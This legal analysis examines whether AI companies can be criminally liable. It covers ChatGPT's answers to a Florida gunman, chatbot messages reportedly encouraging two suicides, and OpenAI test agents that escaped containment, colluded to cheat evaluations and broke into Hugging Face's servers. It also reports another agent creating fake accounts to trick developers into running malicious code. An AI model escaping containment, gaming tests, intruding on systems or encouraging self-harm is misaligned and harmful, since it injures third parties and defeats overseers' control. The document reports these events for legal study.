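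The easiest element to prove would be that another person committed a crime. Prosecutors would have to prove the murders at OpenAI's trial even if Ikner had already been convicted, but Florida law does not require them to convict him first.

Whether OpenAI gave help or encouragement is arguable. MLex's *Tech companies should be liable for chatbot-assisted crimes, Florida AG says* (2026) quotes a September statement in which Uthmeier said that AI is "not a silent tool", because it answers an attacker's questions and "walks someone through the plan". OpenAI's reply that the information was public anyway is weak on this point, because someone who holds a ladder for a burglar is an accomplice even if the burglar could have climbed in without it. OpenAI would do better to argue that it offers the same general service to everybody. The U.S. Supreme Court has accepted versions of that argument in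 two recent cases, both civil.

In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the family of a man killed in an Islamic State attack on an Istanbul nightclub sued Twitter, Facebook and Google, alleging that they had aided the attack by letting the group recruit and raise money on their platforms. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim. It said that aiding and abetting means "conscious, voluntary, and culpable participation in another's wrongdoing", and that the companies had treated the Islamic State like any other user. The companies knew that terrorists used their services and did too little to stop them, but nothing connected the companies to this attack. The Court worried that a looser rule would make phone companies liable for crimes planned by phone.

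In *Smith and Wesson v. Mexico* (2025), Mexico alleged that American gunmakers supplied dealers they knew were selling guns to traffickers for the drug cartels. A federal law shields gunmakers from most lawsuits, so Mexico had to show that they had aided violations of the gun laws. The Court applied the federal criminal rule on aiding and abetting, which makes the decision useful in criminal cases even though the suit was civil. The Court again ruled unanimously for the companies. It reasoned that failing to stop a customer's crimes, even knowingly, showed indifference and was not enough to make the gunmakers participants.

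A prosecutor could argue that ChatGPT did more than Twitter or the gunmakers. Twitter carried messages that other people wrote, and a gunmaker has no contact with the eventual shooter, while ChatGPT wrote its own answers to one user's questions. The Court also said in *Taamneh* that very direct help can make up for weaker evidence of intent. Florida's courts do not have to follow either decision when they apply state law, but they would probably take both seriously.

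On the facts known so far, the charge fails on intent. An accomplice in Florida has to want the crime to happen, and no evidence has emerged that anyone at OpenAI wanted Ikner to shoot people. Uthmeier said that people should be held accountable if they "knew that this type of dangerous behavior might take place" and carried on for profit, but that describes recklessness at most. Ramsden and Loring (2026), two lawyers at Jones Walker, describe the mental state as the central legal difficulty in the Florida investigation.

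An article in the Daily Journal, a California legal newspaper, compares AI developers to the defendant in *People v. Lauria* (1967). Lauria ran a telephone answering service and knew that some of his customers were prostitutes who used it for their work. Prosecutors charged him with conspiracy, and a California appeals court upheld the dismissal of the case, because knowing about a customer's crime is not the same as joining in it. The court listed facts from which a jury could infer that a supplier did intend the crime:

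- The supplier had a stake in it, for example by charging criminals inflated prices.
- The goods or services had no lawful use.
- Criminals bought far more than lawful customers would.

None of these fits ChatGPT. OpenAI does not charge attackers more, and hundreds of millions of people use the product lawfully. The *Lauria* court suggested that for very serious crimes a supplier's knowledge might be enough by itself, but it meant knowledge of what a customer is going to do. OpenAI says it learned of Ikner's account only after the shooting.

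### Manslaughter and the gunman's own choice

A manslaughter charge would not require prosecutors to prove intent. In Florida, manslaughter includes causing a death through "culpable negligence", which means conduct so careless that it shows a reckless disregard for human life. The accused must have known, or reasonably should have known, that the conduct was likely to kill or seriously injure someone.

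The conduct would be a human decision, such as releasing ChatGPT without a filter for conversations that combine guns, crowds and suicide. The prosecutor would still have to attribute that decision to OpenAI. The word "likely" is also a problem, because hardly any of ChatGPT's users attack anyone. But a jury could find that a company was grossly careless if it knew its chatbot was answering questions like Ikner's and ignored an easy fix.

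Causation is harder to prove. An accomplice can be guilty even if the crime would have happened without their help, but a person is guilty of manslaughter only if their conduct caused the death.

The prosecutor would have to show that the two men would not have died without ChatGPT's answers. Reason's opinion article *Don't Blame ChatGPT for the Florida State Shooting* (2026) argues that this is implausible because Ikner could have found everything he wanted with a basic internet search. That is a good objection if the question is whether there would have been a shooting at all, but a homicide charge concerns the deaths of particular people. If an answer from ChatGPT made Ikner come at one hour instead of another, the two men might have lived without it, even if he would have attacked someone else. To make this argument, prosecutors would need evidence that he relied on the answer, and the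 chat logs show only that he asked for it.

Even then, the gunman's decision to shoot comes between OpenAI's conduct and the deaths. Courts have traditionally held that a free and deliberate choice by another person breaks the chain of causation. Many courts now ask whether the choice was foreseeable, and some also ask whether it would be fair to blame the accused.

Florida's courts have sometimes found it unfair to hold a defendant responsible for another person's death. In *Velazquez v. State* (1990), two men had finished a drag race when one unexpectedly turned round, sped back towards the start and died in a crash. Prosecutors charged the other driver with vehicular homicide. An appeals court threw out the charge because the dead man had in effect killed himself by driving recklessly, even though he would not have been there without the race.

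A recent Michigan case is more encouraging for prosecutors. In 2021 James Crumbley bought a pistol for his 15-year-old son, Ethan, who killed four students at his high school four days later. On the morning of the shooting, the school called in both parents over a violent drawing Ethan had made. They left him in class and did not mention the gun. The parents argued that their son's decision to kill broke the chain of causation, but in 2023 an appeals court let the case go to trial because a jury could find that the shooting was foreseeable to the parents. Juries convicted both of involuntary manslaughter in 2024.

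The best-known case about words alone is *Commonwealth v. Carter*, from Massachusetts. In 2014 Michelle Carter, then 17, spent days urging her boyfriend, Conrad Roy, to kill himself. He began an attempt in his truck, became frightened and got out. She told him by phone to get back in, and he died. A judge convicted her of involuntary manslaughter in 2017, and the state's highest court upheld the conviction in 2019.

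The judge accepted that Roy acted by his own choice until he left the truck. He found that Carter then overcame Roy's will and, after putting him in danger, did nothing to get him help. *Carter* therefore shows that words can cause a death even when another person carries out the final act.

But Carter and the Crumbleys each knew about a particular troubled person and had a warning on the day. OpenAI may have known that some of its users would plan violence, but that is very different from knowing about Ikner. It is also hard to argue that ChatGPT overcame his will, because his reported questions suggest that he already had an attack in mind.

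Civil cases may show early on how courts will treat causation. A survivor and others have sued OpenAI in a Florida federal court over the shooting. The company replied to one suit that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. In October 2026 it asked the court to dismiss three suits, arguing that chatbots are not liable when someone uses factual information to commit a crime (Law360, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). If the court decides that the gunman's choice defeats even a civil claim, a manslaughter charge would have little chance of succeeding. Letting the suits continue would help prosecutors only to a limited extent, because they would still have to prove causation beyond a reasonable doubt.

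### The warning before the Canadian shooting

A shooting in Canada raises a harder question of what OpenAI knew. In February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people, five of them schoolchildren, in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. The authorities say she had used ChatGPT for months to plan the attack.

OpenAI had shut down her account months earlier for breaking its rules. According to Michigan Public, the Wall Street Journal reported that employees alarmed by her posts considered alerting the police, but the company decided against it. OpenAI says that a human review "did not identify credible and imminent planning", which its policy required before contacting the police. After the shooting, it discovered that she had opened a second account.

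If those reports are accurate, people at OpenAI had a warning about a particular user, which nobody appears to have had in Florida. That would still not make the company an accomplice, since employees who worry about an attack do not want it to happen. It would be better evidence of recklessness, but OpenAI can reasonably reply that its staff looked at the risk, judged that it was not imminent and closed the account. A prosecutor would also have to identify a law that required the company to call the police, and show that a call months earlier would have prevented the attack.

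Canadian law makes it easier to prosecute a company for the combined conduct of several employees. Under Canada's Criminal Code, an organisation can be guilty of an offence based on negligence even if no single employee was negligent enough to be guilty alone, provided that the responsible senior officers fell far below the expected standard of care. If several people at OpenAI handled the account badly, a Canadian prosecutor could therefore consider their mistakes together.

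No Canadian prosecutor had announced a charge against OpenAI by early December 2026. Canada's government sought changes from the company instead. In a February 2026 letter to Canadian officials, OpenAI said it would report the same account to the police under its revised criteria, according to *New York prosecutors press AI companies to block help with gun violence* (2026). In April it said trained staff review possible threats and can refer cases of imminent and credible danger. OpenAI sets these policies itself and can change them again.

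### The letters from 21 prosecutors

American district attorneys have also made requests rather than bringing charges. By early December 2026, none had announced a charge against an AI company over a chatbot's advice to an attacker or publicly declined to bring one.

On 3 December, a group called Prosecutors Against Gun Violence wrote to OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, DeepSeek, Perplexity, Snap, X and Character.AI. Twenty-one prosecutors signed the letters, including all five of New York City's district attorneys and the chief prosecutors of Denver and Seattle, according to ABC News' *Prosecutors want safeguards to stop AI chatbots from encouraging gun violence* (2026). They asked for meetings and for five safeguards:

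- Chatbots should refuse to give information that could facilitate gun violence, such as how to avoid a background check.
- If a user shows an interest in guns and an intent to hurt themselves or others, the chatbot should switch to a crisis protocol. The user should not be able to undo it by rephrasing the request or calling it role play.
- People should review high-risk conversations about guns and refer serious threats to the police or mental health crisis teams.
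- Companies should publish all their firearms policies in one place.
- Companies should audit those policies for as long as the service runs.

The prosecutors cited three incidents: the attack in British Columbia and two suicides. They did not cite the Florida State shooting. The suicides were those of a 14-year-old in Florida who had been talking to a Character.AI chatbot in 2024 and a 23-year-old in Texas who had been talking to ChatGPT in 2025. AsiaOne's *US prosecutors want safeguards to stop AI chatbots from encouraging gun violence* (2026) quotes excerpts in which the Character.AI chatbot discouraged the boy's doubts about his plan and ChatGPT told the man that he was ready.

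These messages resemble Carter's much more than the answers ChatGPT reportedly gave Ikner. If a person had sent them, knowing what the user was about to do, a prosecutor could consider a charge like hers. But Carter knew that Roy was in danger, and a prosecutor would have to find someone at the company who knew that one of these users was in danger. Prosecutors would face a similar difficulty under laws written for suicide, because Florida punishes anyone who "deliberately" assists a suicide and the Texas offence requires an intent to promote or assist one.

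The companies do not have to answer the letters and face no penalty if they refuse. Prosecutors could obtain internal records with a grand jury subpoena, but not with a letter. The district attorneys wrote that they were committed to working with the companies, while an earlier letter from state attorneys general was more threatening. *AG Sunday Leads Coalition of 42 Attorneys General*, from the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, describes that letter, which the coalition sent to OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and others in December 2025. The attorneys general warned that failing to add safeguards "may violate our respective laws", according to Inside Investigator.

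A request has some advantages over a criminal charge. Prosecutors can ask for things that no law requires, such as human review, and they can ask ten companies at once without proving that any of them did anything wrong. A criminal case covers one company's past conduct, takes years, and may end in an acquittal that other companies treat as permission.

The letters could also become evidence of recklessness, because an executive who has read one can no longer say that nobody warned about chatbots helping with gun violence. If the company then rejects a cheap safeguard and a similar attack follows, a prosecutor could show the jury both the warning and the company's decision. That would help prove culpable negligence, but not that the company wanted the attack or that the attacker would have stopped if the chatbot had refused to answer.

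Some of the safeguards would also have drawbacks for ordinary users. To find the few users planning attacks, a company has to scan a very large number of conversations and have staff read some of them. Eugene Volokh, a free speech scholar at Stanford's Hoover Institution, told Central Florida Public Media (2026) that Uthmeier would have a hard time making a criminal case. He also asked how far people want AI tools to monitor them and guess whether they might be planning crimes. A company that fears prosecution for missing a threat has a reason to report doubtful cases, and some of the people it reports will be novelists, worried parents or gun owners with no violent plans.

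## AI agents that break into computers, and the hacking statutes

Causation is much easier to prove in the computer break-ins of 2026 than in the shooting cases, where a person committed the crime and prosecutors have to connect an AI company to it. In the break-ins, the company's own software entered the victim's servers, with no outsider's decision in between. The difficulty is the mental state, because the main hacking laws in the United States and Britain are aimed at people who mean to get into a computer.

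### The Hugging Face intrusion and later disclosures

In early July 2026, OpenAI was testing several of its models on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises that researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, developed. According to a timeline by Cohen and colleagues, agents left the test environment on 9 July and entered Hugging Face's servers two days later. They were looking for the answers to the exercises. Nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face, as the London law firm Mishcon de Reya stressed in *OpenAI's Autonomous AI Intrusion into Hugging Face* (2026).

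Hugging Face discovered the intrusion before OpenAI did. On 16 July it announced that an AI agent system had carried out about 17,000 actions on its servers, and it reported the attack to law enforcement. OpenAI said on 21 July that the agents were its own. According to a Reuters report cited in Deccan Chronicle's *US State Launches Probe into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach*, OpenAI noticed nothing until well after the attack was over and the FBI knew about it.

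In late August, OpenAI published a technical report, and the research organisations METR and Redwood Research published an independent review. SC Media UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations* reports that about 1,200 agents had worked together to cheat on tests and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. OpenAI's report also bears on what the company could have known. CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, an article on the report, states that the behaviour behind the intrusion had emerged in OpenAI's research environment more than two months earlier. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that OpenAI found evidence that its training may have inadvertently reinforced some of that behaviour.

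OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had entered the systems of three organisations, the first in April. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler compared these incidents with one at Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. Staff there had deliberately given an agent internet access. Between 25 and 28 July, the agent created fake accounts and tried to trick people working on a real software project into running malicious code. The institute's own security monitoring detected the activity.

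Tucker reported that by late September, Meta and Google had made disclosures too. More incidents involving OpenAI's agents became public, including an attack in May on RubyGems, a service that distributes software, and intrusions into Australian government websites.

### The federal hacking offences

Four of the CFAA's offences could plausibly apply to the Hugging Face intrusion. Each concerns a "protected computer", which covers practically any computer connected to the internet.

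| Offence | What the accused must have done | What is missing at Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Obtaining information, section 1030(a)(2) | "intentionally accesses a computer without authorization" and obtains information | Anyone who meant to enter |
| Intentional damage, section 1030(a)(5)(A) | "knowingly causes the transmission of a program, information, code, or command" and "intentionally causes damage" | Anyone who meant to do damage |
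| Reckless damage, section 1030(a)(5)(B) | "intentionally accesses a protected computer without authorization" and "recklessly causes damage" | Anyone who meant to enter |
| Damage and loss, section 1030(a)(5)(C) | The same intentional access, which "causes damage and loss" | Anyone who meant to enter |

The first offence does not require damage or profit. The agents took information from Hugging Face's servers, which they had no permission to access, so only intent is in doubt. In 1986, Congress changed the law to cover people who "intentionally", rather than "knowingly", accessed a computer. A Senate committee explained that it wanted to punish deliberate intrusions, not "mistaken, inadvertent, or careless ones".

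The reckless damage offence looks more promising, but it requires intentional access. Hugging Face had to rebuild compromised machines and hire outside specialists, according to Above the Law's *OpenAI's New Model Hacked A Website On Its Own*, and that probably counts as damage. A prosecutor could also argue that OpenAI's test was reckless. But recklessness is enough only for the damage, as when a hacker breaks into a hospital's network to look around and carelessly crashes it. A company that carelessly allows a break-in has not "intentionally" accessed anything. The fourth offence also requires intentional access, although it requires no mental state for the damage.

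The intentional damage offence requires the accused to have knowingly sent code or commands, but not to have intentionally accessed a computer. A prosecutor might argue that OpenAI's staff, by knowingly starting the agents, caused everything the agents sent. The staff would still need to have intended the damage. Cohen and colleagues cite a 2021 civil case in which a court allowed a CFAA claim against Porsche over a software update that had unintentionally damaged a customer's car. That case differs because Porsche chose to send the update to its customers' cars, while nobody at OpenAI chose to send anything to Hugging Face.

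A prosecutor could try to avoid the problem by relying on the agents' own intent. Above the Law points out that the models were "certainly seeking to access Hugging Face's system on purpose", and cites two scholars, Daniel Gervais and John Nay, who argue that the law should judge intent by how a system functions. Even if a court agreed, it would have to treat the agents' intent as OpenAI's, and the existing attribution rules are based on the intent of a human employee. Kiran Raj, a former senior Justice Department official, told Tucker that this would be "pretty hard to attribute to the companies".

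### What the Justice Department requires of its prosecutors

According to CyberScoop, the Justice Department's charging policy requires federal prosecutors in a CFAA case to be ready to prove that the defendant knew, at the time of the access, the facts that made it unauthorised.

For the July intrusion, this means finding someone at OpenAI who knew at the time that agents were inside Hugging Face's servers without permission. If the company noticed only afterwards, there was no such person. But if an engineer had seen the agents there on the second day and kept them running to see what they would do, a prosecutor could argue that from then on the engineer was intentionally using them to access the servers.

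The policy also tells prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research, such as probing a website for flaws to get them fixed. OpenAI was doing a kind of security research, but on its own models. Its agents entered Hugging Face's servers to get test answers, and Hugging Face had not agreed to take part, so the exemption would fit poorly.

The department can change its charging policy at any time, defendants cannot enforce it in court, and it does not bind state prosecutors. Relaxing the policy would not help much here, though, because the word "intentionally" is in the statute itself.

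### Arguments for and against a charge

Paul Ohm remarked that the published reports would read like a confession if the words "AI agent" became "OpenAI employee". He is right about the evidence of what happened, since prosecutors rarely get such a detailed account of a break-in from the organisation responsible for it. But replacing the agent with an employee also assumes the intent that prosecutors would otherwise have to prove, because an employee who spent days inside another company's servers would obviously know it and mean to be there.

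Leonard Bailey, who used to head the cybersecurity unit in the Justice Department's computer crime section, told CyberScoop that he "would not be looking at a CFAA charge" under the present statute. He also doubted that amending it would help, since computer crime laws are supposed to be technology-neutral. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, thinks a criminal case would be unlikely to succeed. He said in Tech Policy Lab's *Legal gray area surrounds AI models launching cyberattacks, Co-Director says* (2026) that the company would have to be "at least reckless". He explained this as being substantially certain that the crime would occur and going ahead anyway, which is closer to what the Model Penal Code calls knowledge than to recklessness.

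Michael Zweiback, a former federal cybercrime prosecutor in Los Angeles, is more open to a prosecution. He told Tucker that the department has statutes it could use against a company that tested its agents recklessly, and that it would have to decide whether to make an example of such a company. But the CFAA requires intentional access, so it is hard to see how a prosecution under it could succeed unless a court accepts some substitute for that requirement.

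#### The crash test comparison

Even if a court accepted recklessness as a substitute, Above the Law doubts that OpenAI was reckless. Taking the brakes off a car to run a crash test is not automatically a crime, and AI companies routinely remove safeguards to find out how dangerous a model could be. OpenAI had also tried to keep the models contained. When California sued, a company spokesman said the suit singled out OpenAI for a problem every major AI lab had identified, Boone (2026) reported in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. If everyone in the industry tests this way, it is harder to call one company's test a gross deviation from reasonable care.

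The comparison is a good defence of the decision to remove the safeguards, but it is less relevant to whether the containment was adequate. A carmaker that tests a car without brakes has more reason to check the fence around the track. OpenAI likewise had more reason to check its containment, because it was testing whether its models were good at getting past barriers. The law professor Kate Klonick argued in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out* (2026) that the intrusion was an ordinary failure of control by a company that had disabled its own safeguards and "left the door open".

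Warning signs also matter. If an agent had already come close to escaping its test environment in May, running it again in July with the same safeguards would be much harder to defend. Missing a warning sign because nobody read the logs suggests negligence, but a manager's decision to set one aside after reading it could be evidence of recklessness. The prosecutor would need to know who at OpenAI saw which signs and what they understood them to mean.

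#### Whether repetition amounts to knowledge

Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer at Rimon Law, argues that AI companies can no longer claim they did not know their agents could break into computers. Kajunju told CyberScoop that only the company behind the first incident could say that: "Once we've had a second or third or fourth ..." *Autonomous Hacking* (2026), an advisory from the law firm Alston & Bird, takes a similar but more cautious view. It considers intent difficult to prove when an agent does something its operator neither anticipated nor authorised, but says that ignored warnings or disabled safety controls could change the analysis.

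How much repetition proves depends on when the company learned of the earlier incidents. Anthropic's agents first entered another organisation's systems in April, but the company found out only from its review in July, so the April incident proves nothing about what Anthropic knew during any intrusion in between. By August, everyone in the industry had heard of the Hugging Face incident, so it is evidence of what any major lab knew when running tests since then. For OpenAI, the company's own records may matter more than the news. California alleges that company officials told the state they had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, according to *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026). Some of those incidents may not have been break-ins, and no court has yet tested the allegation.

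A company may know that its agents might break into a computer without knowing that they will. Suppose three in ten tests of a certain kind have ended with an agent on someone else's server. Running another with the same barrier would very likely be reckless, but it would not show knowledge in the Model Penal Code's sense, because seven in ten such tests end without a break-in. Even if a prosecutor proved knowledge, the CFAA's access offences require intent, and the prosecutor would have to persuade the court that knowledge was enough. That would be difficult because the 1986 amendment changed "knowingly" to "intentionally".

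Kajunju's argument might be more likely to succeed under state law. California's Comprehensive Computer Data Access and Fraud Act applies to anyone who "knowingly and without permission accesses or causes to be accessed" a computer. For a company that starts an agent, "causes to be accessed" fits better than "accesses", and "knowingly" is easier to prove than "intentionally". The act is a criminal statute, so California district attorneys can enforce it, but they would still need to show that the company knew of more than a general danger.

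### Amazon's case against Perplexity

The leading decision on AI agents under the CFAA comes from Amazon's civil suit against Perplexity, an AI search company. Perplexity makes a web browser with an assistant that can buy things on Amazon for a logged-in user. Amazon told Perplexity to stop and tried to block the assistant, then sued when Perplexity carried on. In March 2026 a federal judge in California ordered Perplexity to keep the assistant off Amazon's password-protected pages while the case continued, reasoning that the users' permission did not count once Amazon had withdrawn its own.

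The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, cancelled the order on 4 August. It held that Amazon was unlikely to prove that Perplexity had accessed its computers. The court reasoned that the user is accessing Amazon, because the assistant is "a tool, not a person" (quoted in Ravia and Hammer, *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity's AI Shopping Agent*, 2026). It noted that the assistant ran in the browser on the user's own computer and that Perplexity did not communicate directly with Amazon's servers. The court left the ruling in place on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

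Perplexity built its assistant to visit shopping sites, and its customers sent it to Amazon. Those visits were clearly intentional, so the parties argued about who was accessing the computers and whose permission counted. Those questions are easy in the Hugging Face incident, because OpenAI was running the agents itself, for its own test, and no customer had an account that could have given them permission. But it is unclear whether anyone intended the access to Hugging Face, which was not the dispute in Amazon's case.

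The ruling could still help both sides in a case about a runaway agent. If an agent is only a tool, a prosecutor can argue that its access belongs to whoever was using it, which in July was OpenAI. The judges expressly left open whether a provider's control over an agent could count as entering someone's servers on other facts. They also described Perplexity's assistant as one that "cannot operate wholly independently" (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, *9th circuit reverses injunction and holds*, 2026), whereas OpenAI's agents were acting without anyone's direction. The most useful point for the defence may be that the court read any ambiguity in the CFAA against liability, even in a civil case, because the same words define a crime.

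Jeff Wu, a former corporate lawyer, proposes a different test in *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization*, based on whom the agent was acting for. An agent that does what its user asked would have the user's permission, unless the provider was using the session for its own purposes. This would protect Perplexity but not OpenAI, since finding test answers served no user. Wu also says that the intent in a CFAA case has to be a human's, so his test would identify OpenAI as responsible for the access without showing that it had committed a crime.

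### The June executive order and the lack of a public investigation

On 2 June 2026, five weeks before the intrusion, President Trump signed an executive order on AI and security. It directed the attorney general to "prioritize the enforcement" of the CFAA against anyone who uses AI to access or damage a computer illegally. It specifically mentioned people who use AI agents to unlawfully obtain data that is then used for a criminal or unlawful purpose.

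Cohen and colleagues told clients that the order and the July incidents together create a new risk of prosecution. The order may well affect how prosecutors spend their time, but a president cannot add an offence to a statute or remove its intent requirement. The order's instruction to prioritise illegal access also leaves open whether an accidental break-in by an agent is illegal. Its passage about agents describes someone who uses them to steal data for a further crime. OpenAI's agents took answers to a test, and nobody has suggested that OpenAI used those answers for anything criminal.

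Kash Patel took a similarly narrow position when he told Congress that the FBI would concentrate on people who build models to commit crimes. He reasoned that the government should not punish someone who lawfully created a model that "a criminal took" and changed. That is fair for misuse by outsiders, but no criminal took OpenAI's models. Attorney General Todd Blanche took a broader position, saying that the department would investigate if "anyone associated with AI violates criminal law".

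Tucker reported that, as of 24 September, the FBI had not publicly announced an investigation into any of the break-ins. No criminal investigation or charge over the Hugging Face intrusion had become public by early December. The FBI often keeps investigations confidential, so one may exist.

State enforcers have been more active, mostly using civil powers, as in Alabama's subpoena and California's lawsuit. Delaware's Department of Justice has also subpoenaed OpenAI, a year after approving the company's conversion to a for-profit structure (Baker, 2026, *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*). The department can prosecute any state crime, but it also brings civil cases, so the subpoena does not by itself mean that criminal charges are coming.

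### What difference it makes that Hugging Face has not sued

The CFAA lets anyone who suffers damage or loss from a violation sue for compensation, generally if the loss is at least $5,000. Hugging Face would be the obvious plaintiff, but it is not known to have sued. It normally has two years from discovering the damage to do so. Klonick reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, thanked OpenAI's team and said it was "quite mind-blowing that all of this happened autonomously", and that OpenAI gave Hugging Face access to its models for cyber defence.

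To win a suit, Hugging Face would have had to prove the same violation as prosecutors in a criminal case, including intentional access, but only on the balance of probabilities. The suit could therefore have produced the first ruling on how to judge intent when an AI agent breaks into a computer, and prosecutors would have learned from the result without risking an acquittal. Hugging Face could also have demanded OpenAI's internal messages and questioned its engineers under oath. As of early December, enforcers had to use their own subpoenas to get that information.

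Prosecutors do not need a victim's permission to bring charges, and they can compel Hugging Face to hand over its logs. But a jury may wonder why the government is calling something a serious crime when the injured company's chief executive reacted with admiration, and prosecutors will consider that when deciding which cases to take.

On 29 September the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), which has a much weaker connection to the attack, sued OpenAI in San Francisco (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*). LASST alleges that OpenAI broke California's anti-hacking act. It seeks an injunction against further unauthorised access by the company or its agents, but no damages. OpenAI says the suit is "completely without merit".

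The agents did not break into LASST's computers, so LASST is suing under the state's unfair competition law, which requires it to show that it lost money or property. LASST says it had to divert staff and funds to deal with the hack. If the judge finds that insufficient, the case could end without a decision on whether OpenAI broke the hacking law. Hugging Face would not have this problem if it sued.

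LASST also relies on a recent California statute, AB 316, which bars a company from arguing in its defense that its AI caused the harm autonomously. The statute may rule out that defense, but it does not prove that OpenAI knowingly caused the access, and it applies only in civil cases. Anthropic, which has had incidents of its own, has warned that liability for autonomous AI is an open legal question, according to *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* (Kovacs, 2026).

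### Britain's Computer Misuse Act

British prosecutors would face much the same problem. Under section 1 of the Computer Misuse Act 1990, it is an offence to make a computer perform any function "with intent to secure access to any program or data", if the person knows the access is unauthorised. An employee who expected the agent to stay inside the test would lack that intent and so would not be guilty. The intent does not have to concern a particular computer, however, so an employee who told an agent to break into whatever it could find would be guilty even if they did not have Hugging Face in mind.

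Mishcon de Reya suggests that the act may not cover a company that was only reckless or negligent in designing, containing or releasing an AI system. Some of the act's offences do cover recklessness. Section 3 applies to someone who does an unauthorised act in relation to a computer and is reckless about whether it will impair the computer's operation, and a more serious offence covers acts that cause or risk serious damage to, for example, human welfare or national security. But both offences require the person to know that what they are doing is unauthorised. As in the CFAA, recklessness can be enough for the damage but not for the intrusion itself.

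In the AI Security Institute incident, staff knew that their agent could reach the internet because they had deliberately given it access, and they had also switched off the model provider's safeguards. A prosecutor would find it easier than in OpenAI's case to show that they accepted some risk to outsiders. But to convict any of them under section 3, the prosecutor would have to prove that that person knew the agent was doing something unauthorised to someone else's computer, and the institute says it contained the agent within about an hour of the first alert. Mishcon de Reya asks whether Parliament should make it a crime to recklessly or negligently release a system that can cause this kind of harm, and American proposals for a new corporate offence are aimed at the same gap.

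## Earlier prosecutions over dangerous products, from the Ford Pinto to self-driving cars

Prosecutors were trying to fit old criminal laws to new kinds of corporate harm long before AI agents broke into servers. The closest precedents involve cars and power lines, and prosecutors in those cases charged either the company or the driver.

| Case | Harm | Defendant and charge | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
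| Ford Pinto, Indiana, 1978 | Three deaths | Ford: reckless homicide | Acquittal, 1980 |
| Uber test car, Arizona, 2018 | One death | The safety driver: negligent homicide | Guilty plea to endangerment, 2023 |
| PG&E power line, California, 2018 | 85 deaths | PG&E: involuntary manslaughter | 84 guilty pleas, 2020 |
| Tesla on Autopilot, California, 2019 | Two deaths | The driver: vehicular manslaughter | No contest plea and probation, 2023 |
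| Cruise driverless car, California, 2023 | One injury | Cruise: false report to a regulator | Deferred prosecution and a $500,000 fine, 2024 |

### The Ford Pinto trial

On 10 August 1978 a van hit a 1973 Ford Pinto from behind on a highway near Goshen, Indiana. The Pinto burst into flames, and the three teenagers in it died. A month later a grand jury indicted Ford for reckless homicide. Prosecutors did not charge the van's driver, according to WRTV's *1980* (2020). *Corporate Homicide* (Swigert and Farrell, 1980) reports that the grand jurors relied on evidence that Ford knew the fuel tank was badly designed and had worked out that compensating victims would cost less than repairing the cars. The best-known Ford memo, however, weighed the costs and benefits to society of a safety rule for the whole industry, not Ford's own legal bills.

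Ford argued that a company could not commit homicide because the statute referred to killing "another human being," which implied a human killer. The judge disagreed. Indiana had revised its criminal code in 1976 to make corporations liable.

The date of the law still helped Ford. The company had designed and sold the car years earlier, and the ban on retroactive crimes meant that the jury could not convict it for those decisions. The judge limited the question of recklessness to the 41 days before the crash. By then the federal safety regulator had found the fuel system defective, and Ford had announced a recall of 1.5 million cars. The prosecutor, Michael Cosentino, therefore had to prove that Ford had been reckless in failing to warn owners or fix their cars sooner, which was difficult because the company was already recalling the car.

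The two sides also disputed the speed of the crash, since a safer fuel tank would have saved the teenagers only if the impact was fairly slow. Cosentino put the difference in speed between the vehicles at about 30 miles per hour. Both sides largely agreed that any small car would leak fuel at impacts above 40 to 45 miles per hour. According to Pulaski History's *Ford Pinto Trial 45 Years Later*, Ford's first witness, a hospital orderly, testified that the Pinto's driver told him before she died that her car had been standing still. If she was right, the van hit the Pinto at the van's full speed of perhaps 50 miles per hour, and the design of the tank probably made no difference.

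The jury acquitted Ford on 13 March 1980 after about 26 hours of deliberation, having first voted eight to four for acquittal. Leibman (1981), in *Foreword*, a survey of Indiana product liability law, reports that the jurors never settled the question of speed and concludes that Ford's efforts to hurry the recall were "probably decisive". Some jurors said they did not consider the Pinto a safe car but had not seen enough evidence to convict.

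The jurors had not seen all of Cosentino's evidence, either. The judge excluded Ford's crash tests on earlier Pintos, and he later refused to admit other documents that Cosentino considered crucial, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Judge in Pinto crash case admits making key errors*. Cosentino had a trial budget of $20,000, while Ford reportedly spent more than $1 million on its defence. The court could have fined the company at most $30,000. In a civil case over another Pinto fire, a California jury had awarded $125 million in punitive damages, which the judge reduced to $3.5 million.

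#### Whether weighing costs against lives is reckless

In *Is Pinto a Criminal?*, the law professor Richard Epstein argued that Cosentino should never have brought the case. He reasoned that because civil courts expect carmakers to weigh the cost of a safety measure against the harm it would prevent, evidence that Ford did this could not also prove a crime. He gave the example of a $10 part that would prevent 180 deaths and 180 injuries if Ford put it in 20 million vehicles, at a total cost of $200 million. Under the civil rules, Ford would be right to leave the part out if those deaths and injuries were valued at less than that. Epstein wrote that to prove recklessness, a prosecutor must show that Ford's own staff believed the car was unreasonably dangerous. The Pinto's chief engineer had testified that keeping the tank well away from the passengers was the safest choice.

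Epstein is right that a jury should not treat a cost-benefit memo as proof of guilt. AI companies make similar trade-offs when they decide how many harmless questions a chatbot may refuse in order to block a few dangerous ones. But his test depends on what the engineers sincerely believed, which favours a company whose staff have persuaded themselves that a risk is acceptable. It also concerns the sale of the car in 1973, whereas the jury had to judge Ford's conduct in the summer of 1978, when the company already had the regulator's finding.

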